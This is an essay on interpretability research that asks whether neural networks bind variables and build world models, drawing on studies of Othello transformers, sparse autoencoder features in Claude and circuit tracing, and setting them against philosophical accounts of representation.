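Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to keep track of variables, which a classical computer can do with a few lines of code. A variable is a name that can stand for different values at different times. A classical computer treats the name as an address in memory and looks up the value stored there, but a transformer has no such operation built in.

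Each program had 16 lines that gave a value to a variable, followed by a line that asked for the value of one of them. The variables were single letters and the values were digits. Here is a shorter program of the same kind, with lines separated by semicolons:

b = 8; k = 3; q = b; m = k; z = q; d = m; #z:

The last line is a query for z. The answer is 8, because z equals q, q equals b, and b equals 8. This chain has three steps. The other lines form a second, irrelevant chain that leads to 3. In the real programs, the chain leading to the answer had between one and four steps, and irrelevant chains could also branch off from it.

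The transformer had 12 layers with eight heads each, and a running vector of 512 numbers for every character. It started from random weights and trained only on 450,000 of these programs with their answers. It learned in three stages.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answered with a digit, but little better than guessing |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | rose to 56% | Mostly gave the number on line 1 or line 2 |
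| 34,000 to 105,400 | rose to over 99.9% | Followed the chain of assignments |

The second-stage shortcut works surprisingly well because of how the programs were made. The first line always contains a number, since there are no earlier variables to refer to. The program generator also favoured long chains, extending each with a probability proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three steps was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. Long chains therefore tended to start near the top. Wu and colleagues chose the cubic rule to stop the network from picking the number at the end of the longest chain. In their early experiments with easier programs, models had used similar shortcuts to solve the task without following the assignments.

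Five more training runs from different random starting weights went through the same three stages. To check for memorisation, Wu and colleagues held out a tenth of the combinations of variables and numbers from the training programs for testing, and the network learned just as well.

### Following the number through the layers

To find out how the trained network works, the researchers ran it on two programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, such as b = 8 and b = 5. Then they reran the first program, replacing the vector for one character at one layer with the corresponding vector from the second. If the network now answered 5, that vector must have been carrying the number to the answer. By repeating this for every character and layer, they could follow the number through the network.

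In most programs whose answer isn't near the top, the number moves along the chain. In the example, it starts at the 8 in "b = 8", then appears at the b in "q = b", the q in "z = q", and finally the z and the colon in the last line. Most of this happens in layers 6 to 9. Attention heads move the number from one line to another. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and the third step, so the steps don't have entirely separate mechanisms.

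For this to work, the vector at the end of a line such as "q = b" has to hold both the name q, so that later lines can find it, and the number 8, so that they can copy it. Wu and colleagues found the two in different parts of the vector. They took the 256 main directions in which these vectors vary and used classifiers to select 10 that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. The running vectors thus serve as a memory in which the network can look up a value by its name.

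Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the values of all the variables from the network's state at the end of each line. The best probe got only 31% of the assigned variables right, and they conclude that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But information in this transformer flows only from earlier characters to later ones, and the question comes last, so the network can't treat the relevant chain differently from the others while it processes the 16 assignments. The values are more likely to be spread over the lines, with each line holding its own, and a probe that reads a single vector would miss most of them.

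The network still uses the shortcut from the second stage. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has more than one step, the number goes straight to the final colon early in processing, without passing along the chain. The newer mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the answer is elsewhere. As a result, the network does well on programs of 2 to 25 lines if the answer is on line 2 or later, but not always if it is on line 1. The shortcut should make those programs the easiest, yet accuracy drops sharply when they have fewer than 14 lines or more than 17.

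The account of the newer mechanism also has gaps. In programs with four steps, the researchers couldn't trace the number past the second. They report that the network can follow chains of up to 13 steps if the answer isn't on the first two lines, though no chain in its training data had more than four. A mechanism that takes one step per layer and operates mostly in layers 6 to 9 couldn't follow 13 steps one after another. The network might combine several steps into one, for example by going straight from z to b when z equals q and q equals b. Very long chains may also make guessing easier. In a program with 16 assignments, a chain of 13 steps leaves only three other lines, so the program can contain at most four different numbers.

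### Binding in language models

A small network trained only on assignments might do something that language models don't. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, using short texts about where people live. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok".

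Feng and Steinhardt found that the model marks the name and country in each pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. The vector at "France" is roughly the sum of a vector for France and a tag for the first pair, and the vector at "Thailand" combines a vector for Thailand with a tag for the second. If this is right, swapping the two countries' tags should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". Accuracy on the original facts fell from 99% or more to 3% or less. Swapping the names' tags as well restored it to at least 97%. Using random vectors in place of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

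The same kind of tag worked for different tasks, and the researchers could transfer tags from one task to another. But in a question-answering task of another form, the models used a different mechanism.

Texts with only two or three pairs are easy. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine language models on lists of up to 20 pairs and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. To distinguish the three, the researchers used two texts at a time. For example, the first text might say that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and ask what Tim loves. The second might say that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and ask what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the first. The model's answer then depends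 on what kind of information the vector carries.

| What the vector picks out | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" itself | pie |

At the beginning and end of the list, the models relied almost entirely on a pair's place in the list. In the middle, this information was less precise and often pointed to a neighbouring pair, and by itself it explained only about 20% of the answers. There the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that adds up the contributions of all three, and its predictions of a model's answer probabilities scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A formula that used only the place in the list scored 0.44, worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

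Binding is harder when a system has to fit a whole scene into a single vector. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, turns each picture into one vector and each caption into another, then compares them. In 2022 Thrush and colleagues tested it on pairs of pictures whose captions contained the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP matched both pictures and both captions correctly for 8% of the pairs, compared with about 17% for guessing and 86% for people.

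If a scene's vector were the sum of the vectors for red, cube, blue and sphere, it would be the same for a red cube and a blue sphere as for a blue cube and a red sphere. Adding binding tags to the words wouldn't help, because the sum wouldn't show which tag belonged to which word. Tags work in language models because each token keeps its own vector. But CLIP's vectors are more informative than simple sums. Koishigarina and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes could recover which attribute went with which object from either the picture's vector or the caption's, but that CLIP made little use of this information when comparing the two. Matching improved a lot when they applied one more trained table of weights to the caption's vector before the comparison. Many newer systems avoid the problem by giving a language model a separate vector for each patch of the picture.

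### Which horn the evidence supports

Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation, which helps describe what Wu and colleagues' network achieved. A step in a computation is content-specific if it gives good results only because of the particular things its input and output are about. Inferring "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog" is content-specific because it relies on what dogs are like, so it is no guide to what we should infer about parrots. Inferring "Abe flies" from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" is non-content-specific because the same step works for robins or anything else.

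This distinction is about how a system processes its representations, whereas the debate after Fodor and Pylyshyn was mostly about whether representations have parts. A system could have representations with sentence-like parts and still need to learn a separate response to each representation. Non-content-specific steps don't require variables, since the inference about Abe is about sparrows throughout. Shea thought the steps in ordinary deep networks were mostly content-specific, but allowed that a network could learn non-content-specific ones.

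Wu and colleagues' network learned to keep track of variables. It moves a number from line to line in the same way regardless of the number or the variables' names. It can't have learned a separate response to every situation, because 16 variables that each hold one of ten digits have 10¹⁶ possible combinations, and it was trained on 450,000 programs. If the first horn of the dilemma is that networks without built-in symbols cannot process information systematically, this result refutes it.

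Millière and Buckner describe the network's development as a move from content-bound shortcuts to a content-independent mechanism, but the shortcuts aren't quite content-bound. Copying the number from line 1 also works the same way for every number and variable, though line 1 is often irrelevant. Treating all contents alike is therefore not enough for systematicity, because a system can apply the wrong procedure uniformly.

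Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that nothing about transformers guarantees the right procedure. The same network was unsystematic for thousands of training steps, and could have stayed that way if the programs had been easier. An explanation of its success therefore has to include the task, which was hard enough to rule out most shortcuts. Cao and Yamins explained the visual system similarly, by arguing that a hard task allows few solutions. It isn't obvious that people are different. If children become systematic because language and the world require it, or if evolution made brains systematic for the same reason, then explaining human systematicity doesn't require an architecture that guarantees it either.

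The second horn fits the network better, since finding a value by its name is what a classical memory does. But saying that the network *merely* implements a classical system implies that one could explain its behaviour while ignoring its details, and its mistakes can't be explained that way. Nothing in a classical interpreter would make it fail when the answer is on line 1 of a 12-line program, and nothing in a classical list would make the positions in the middle harder to tell apart. Predicting these failures requires knowing about the shortcut and how the models encode a pair's place in a list.

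In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the circuit, or causally responsible part of the network, that completes syllogisms such as "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". They found one that suppresses the middle term, B, which appears in both premises but doesn't belong in the conclusion. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the forms of syllogism that the models completed with at least 60% accuracy. But other attention heads, which carry common-sense knowledge, partly contaminated the process. Millière and Buckner summarise the finding as showing that what a model has learned about the world can override the circuit when the two conflict. For example, "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds" together imply that penguins can fly, but a model that has learned about penguins may not draw that conclusion.

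People are prone to the same interference, and more readily accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Shea's account of concepts would explain why. A concept such as PENGUIN can be used both in general inferences that would work for any animal and in learned transitions specific to penguins. He thinks this combination is useful because general procedures are flexible but can take a lot of computation, while learned responses are fast but limited to familiar cases.

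None of these experiments shows that transformers have a language of thought. Millière and Buckner discuss Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's strict standard for inference, which requires sentence-like representations and logical rules that operate on them. Wu and colleagues' network stores names with values, more like an address book than a set of sentences, and its task contains nothing that corresponds to "not", "if" or "all". The syllogism circuit is closer to the standard, since it deals with "all" and works across many subjects. But it suppresses the middle term to choose the next word, which could give the right conclusion without any internal state that represents the whole of "All A are B".

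## The Othello transformer and whether networks model a world

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common dismissal that a language model trained to predict the next token only predicts tokens. People who argue this way mistake the training objective for a description of everything the system does, and they overlook the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Evolution selects animals for leaving offspring, but bats also echolocate, because echolocation helped their ancestors reproduce. Predicting tokens well may likewise require a network to keep track of something besides tokens.

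Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that any network does this. To find out, researchers have to look inside a network, preferably one trained on data from a source they fully understand. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then checked whether it had learned to keep track of the board.

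### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves directly shows which squares are full, but finding who holds them takes some work.

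The transformer had eight layers, and its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which players can move (the four central squares are occupied from the start). Its input didn't state that there was a board, or that C5 is next to D5. One copy was trained on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white, and the table gives their error rates in the best layer for these two copies and an untrained one.

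| Network | Most probable move is illegal | Linear probe errors | Non-linear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorisation can't explain the network's low rate of illegal moves. Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

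The untrained network serves as a control for the probes. A non-linear probe has its own hidden layer, so it might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. But the untrained network's activations also contain such traces, and the probe got a quarter of the squares wrong using them.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network linearly encodes whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), whereas the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect its colour. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black, white and empty.

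The exclusive-or problem explains the difference. A disc is black if either it belongs to the opponent or it is black's turn, but not both. Only a probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour from these two facts. A linear probe can still identify the empty squares, which make up about half the board on average, and random guesses about the colour of the discs would bring its accuracy to about 75%. The network's coding also suits the game, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

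### Flipping one disc

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers changed it and checked which moves the network then favoured. Suppose black opens at C5 (row C, column 5). The white disc at D5 is now between black discs at C5 and E5, so it turns black, and white moves next. An experimenter then edits the network's activations so that D5 counts as white again.

| | Black discs | White discs | White's legal moves |
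|---|---|---|---|
| Actual board | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited board | C5, D4, E5 | D5, E4 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

On the actual board, white can play C6 because that traps the black disc at D5 against the white disc at E4. On the edited board, the disc at D5 is white, so C6 is no longer legal, but B5, D3 and F5 become legal because they trap black discs against D5.

Nanda and colleagues make such an edit by adding a vector to the network's running vector x at every layer:

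x′ = x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for "D5 is mine" and α sets the size of the push. If the network uses the state of D5 to choose moves, C6 should become improbable and B5, D3 and F5 probable. The network can't have learned this response from examples of the edited board in training, because no legal game reaches that board. Black's first move always leaves white with a single disc.

Li and colleagues had used a more laborious method, adjusting the activations step by step until the probe's output matched the edited board. They tried it on 1,000 boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones. If an edited board had five legal moves, for example, they took the network's five most probable moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones it had missed. Adjusting the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from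 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Nanda and colleagues' simpler method reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Li and colleagues had to edit several layers. In one of their examples, the network restored a flipped disc to its original colour in the next layer, and stopped only when they repeated the edit.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout, with very similar features. Probes also seem able to read the state of a model's world whether or not the model predicts tokens. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) compares Othello with Rayworld, an environment in which a model predicts numerical frames. Making a Rayworld model predict tokens instead changed the probes' scores by at most 0.013.

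### When a correspondence counts as a model

One might say that the network contains a map of the board. Philosophers call the relation between a map and its territory a structural correspondence, meaning that one can pair the parts of the map with the parts of the territory so that relations among the map's parts mirror relations among the territory's parts.

Such correspondences are easy to find. If we pair 64 grains of sand with the squares of an Othello board, some relation among the grains will match "is next to", even if it is only that they appear together on a suitable list. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog in whose brain the distances between patterns of activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog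 represents the asteroids.

Most defenders of this approach therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. For Williams, this means that the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations, and that its success must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside. For instance, cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to neighbouring places excite each other strongly. In some models of navigation, the rat uses these links to find short routes, and would get lost if they matched the wrong places.

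The Othello edits come close to meeting both conditions. Williams warns that changing individual activations doesn't test whether a system is sensitive to the *relations* between them. Li and colleagues found that the probe directions for the 64 squares form a shape somewhat like the board's grid, but the edits don't show that the network uses this shape. The edits do show that changing one disc in the network's representation correctly changes which other squares it predicts as legal moves, so the later layers must relate each square to the others on its lines. The network's success at finding legal moves depends on this, which seems enough for an exploited correspondence, even if the structure lies more in the connections between layers than in the arrangement of the vectors.

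Researchers disagree about what a "world model" requires. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers have converged on a modest definition, an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. Millière and Buckner's minimal definition adds that the representation must preserve structure and affect behaviour, which amounts to an exploited correspondence. They also discuss two stricter standards, one requiring the model to be globally coherent, meaning that it respects all the constraints of its domain, and the other requiring the system to use the model for planning.

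### A bag of heuristics

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual two-step account, in which the network updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The network can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

The Othello transformer seems to combine many local rules. Researchers found one unit that responds when the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are already full. The unit then makes the network more likely to represent B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. It responds regardless of who held B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also doesn't apply the same rule to other parts of the board. Millière and Buckner call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules, some of them in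 conflict, that together usually give the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough to identify them. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it uses both the board and the simpler clues.

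A collection of local rules can still produce a consistent board, so coherence must be tested separately. Checking only whether moves are legal is a poor test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

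They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If the lists lead to different boards, it should find continuations that are legal after one but not the other, which they call distinction.

The Othello network trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly and usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. Millière and Buckner cite this paper as evidence against a coherent model in the Othello network, but the evidence applies only to the championship version. Nanda and colleagues edited the network trained on random games.

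### Impossible streets and nonsensical forces

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues found clearer failures in models of Manhattan. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through the city's 4,580 intersections, using shortest paths for some models and random walks for others. The last column of the table shows how often a model still reached its destination by a valid route when each turn it chose had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

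| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | about 100% |

The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Real routes with mistakes added at the same rate produced a much better map, so occasional mistakes don't explain the result. The high probe scores show that one can read a model's current location from its activations even if the model has no consistent map. As in Othello, random data helped more than expert data, probably because expert data covers only a small part of what the rules allow.

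In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on the positions of simulated planets, and it accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. The formulas that best fitted the network's force predictions did not resemble this law, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

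*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational force failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear. One explanation is that the task didn't require it. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network can likewise predict positions by continuing an ellipse, without calculating any forces. Finding legal moves in Othello without keeping track of the discs is much harder.

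But the Othello result was mixed in this study as well. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled examples, and checked which other boards got the same label. The networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently. This may partly be because disc positions are harder to recover from the last layer than from the one before it. In Li and colleagues' network, the non-linear probe's error rate rose from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth, as one would expect if the last layer turns the board into a choice of move. New training that builds on the last layer would then draw more readily on legal moves than on disc positions.

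So the network trained on random games has a model in the minimal sense, and its predictions are largely coherent, although it computes the board by a patchwork of rules and doesn't readily reuse that board representation for other tasks. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plans by playing out sequences of future moves. Doing so would have helped little in training, because random moves can't be foreseen. They note, however, that Jenner and colleagues found a mechanism for looking several moves ahead in a transformer trained on chess.

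These distinctions matter because people have drawn large conclusions from the Othello experiment. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited it to support the view that language models build world models and, with qualifications, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction, but argues that calling this a world model doesn't bring us closer to understanding.

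### Whether "representation" explains anything extra

Krakauer and Ramsey's point about causal mediators in neuroscience also threatens the minimal claim about the Othello transformer. Past moves cause a pattern of activations, which causes a choice of next move, and adding that the pattern is *about* D5 may explain nothing more. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which would depend partly on how higher-level operations use the state.

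In one reply, *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that neuroscientists need to talk about representations to justify relating a neuron to an edge in the world instead of to all the causes in between. In Othello, many different sequences of moves lead to the same board. Describing the network's activations as a representation of the board picks out what those sequences have in common.

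Another reply is that describing the pattern as a representation allows new predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that questions about computation and representation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. Someone who took a pattern to represent D5 could predict that a certain edit would rule out C6 and allow B5, D3 and F5, even for a board that no game can reach. Someone who knew only that the pattern mediates between past and future moves couldn't predict this.

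Krakauer and Ramsey could derive the same predictions by saying that the mediator's causal role happens to mirror that of a disc at D5. But their explanation would then rely on the same correspondence with the board, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether the state can be *wrong*. On a teleosemantic account, it can be if training selected it for tracking the disc, and such errors should then help explain illegal moves. They explain less late in the game, because the board decoded by the probes contains more errors while the network can often find legal moves by other means.

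Krakauer holds the more demanding view that a representation must be used consciously and deliberately in the absence of the thing represented, as in planning or imagination. The Othello network doesn't meet that standard, and Krakauer's criticism is that much of what neuroscientists call representation doesn't either.

### From Othello to language

Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves and the rules determine everything about the board, whereas text doesn't determine the facts it describes. Williams points out that if a language model's states for countries and capitals are arranged like the real ones, the model may only be exploiting a match between those states and the statistics of text, which partly match the world.

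Some evidence suggests that language models use relations between their internal states. Merullo and colleagues extracted a vector from a model as it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding this vector in other contexts often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. This shows that the model is sensitive to an internal relation, but not whether that relation reflects geography or word co-occurrence, since "Beijing" is both the capital of China and a word that often appears near "China".

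Williams proposes an experiment that uses cases where word statistics differ from the facts. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the country's capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. They would first have to decide what counts as success. A model trained only to predict text succeeds by giving probable continuations, while one also trained to answer truthfully succeeds by getting the facts right.

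In 2023 Chen and colleagues did part of this with the locations of cities. When they pushed a model's activations away from a city's true coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they scored the answers on whether they were true, although their models had learned only to predict text, and they did not make a comparable change to how well the activations matched word statistics.

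## The features found inside Claude and what does the representing

To carry out Williams's experiment, researchers would first have to find a language model's states for countries and their capitals. With the Othello model, they knew to look for the state of each square, but nobody has a list like that for a language model, and a probe finds only properties that someone thought to test for. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, therefore trained a second network to split Claude's activations into recurring parts, then worked out what each part responds to. One part responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to bugs in computer code. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such parts are vehicles of representation or only a convenient summary of the activations.

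### Single units and directions

A single unit, often called a neuron, is the obvious candidate for a vehicle, but some units respond to several apparently unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early convolutional network for recognising images, some units respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but one well-known unit responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If its content is whatever makes it respond, it represents "cat or car", which is the disjunction problem again. Units like this one seem to be even more common in language models.

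Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the linear representation hypothesis, which identifies a feature with a direction in activation space. An activation vector is then a sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Word vectors provide the best-known evidence. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

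A single unit is also a direction, along which only that unit's activation changes, but often nothing in the network makes that direction special. An engineer could rotate every running vector in a transformer and undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and the outputs would stay the same. The units' directions are special only where a step such as ReLU acts on each unit separately. Even there, features may not line up with units if the network stores more features than it has units. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

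### Five features in a plane

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so one might expect two units to store at most two features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then restore it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Given five features and two units, a network stored only the two most important features if all five were usually active, but stored all five if each was rarely active. If the features were both rarely active and equally important, the network spaced their directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

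To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h and that feature's direction. The dot product of two directions is cos 72° = 0.31 when they are 72 degrees apart and cos 144° = −0.81 when they are 144 degrees apart. The table shows the values the network reads when feature A is active alone and when A and C are active together.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
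| After subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C active | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the threshold removes all the interference but also lowers A's reading to 0.69. The trained networks corrected this by making the directions slightly longer. When A and C are both active, the network outputs B, which is absent, and neither A nor C.

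Superposition is useful if features are rarely active at the same time. If each of five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 2% contain more. Superposition also depends on the non-linear ReLU step, without which the network cannot filter out the interference and storing extra features is never worthwhile.

### Recovering the directions

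The two units in this example would look as puzzling as the unit for cats and cars. If A lies along the first unit's direction, that unit also responds positively to B and E, which may have nothing to do with A. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the original directions from the activations alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one to rebuild each activation vector x from a large set of features:

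fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)
x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the other term penalises activating features, and λ sets the balance between them. Including the length ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from reducing the penalty simply by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

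The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the autoencoder has the five correct directions and receives a vector of length 1 pointing along B. It could rebuild the vector with B at strength 1, or by combining B's neighbours, A and C. Because A and C partly cancel, each would need a strength of 1.62. Both ways rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty is 3.24λ for the pair and λ for B alone.

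### The Golden Gate Bridge and a misspelt variable

Templeton and colleagues applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The researchers chose these sizes, so they are not a count of what Claude represents. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations.

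One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects Claude's output in a way that matches what it appears to represent, but activation this strong puts Claude far outside its normal range.

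A feature for errors in code gave more discriminating results. It responded to a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in three programming languages, and to mistakes such as division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a mistake that wasn't there. When they set it well below zero on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Both interventions therefore changed the output in the expected direction, as Harding's test for use requires.

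For 82% of a sample of features, no unit in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so these features weren't just individual units. The strongest activations nearly always matched the researchers' descriptions, but the researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responded whenever its subject came up. A feature that seems to be about bridges may be about something narrower.

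### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers developed circuit tracing to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features cannot do. Friedman and Duede explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that the method replaces parts of the model with simpler substitutes, trained to give the same outputs with far fewer activations. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

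In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer.

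They also gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The Othello network showed no sign of planning like this.

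The rhyme also bears on when a state that guides what a system does counts as a representation. Zina Ward's answer, as Sprevak and Fallon summarise it, is that the state must be partly separable from any one behaviour, or it is merely a trigger. The state for "green" seems to meet this condition, because it affected the choice of several words leading up to "green". It also concerned a word that the model had not yet written, which meets part of Krakauer's requirement that representations work in the absence of what they represent. None of this shows that the model used the state consciously.

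Attribution graphs describe the substitute model, so interventions on the original model are an essential check. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Counting characters on a curve

Models represent some quantities for which using a separate direction for each value seems clumsy. For example, a language model can predict where lines will break in fixed-width text, which requires a count of the characters in the current line, even though the model receives tokens of varying length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the token lengths and encodes the total as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of its activation space. An autoencoder breaks this curve into features, each active over its own range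 of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to the place cells in a rat's brain.

Attention heads then twist the curve, which helps the model detect when the line is nearly full. To see how this could work in a simplified case, suppose each character moves the count 3 degrees around a circle, and a second circle encodes the line width in the same way. A width of 80 is at 240 degrees and a count of 75 is at 225. If a head turns the width back by 15 degrees, the two coincide and the dot product of their unit vectors reaches its maximum, 1. At a count of 45, the vectors are at right angles and the product is 0. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters are left, whatever the width. This wouldn't work if the numbers lay on a straight line through the origin, because their product would keep growing as the count rose.

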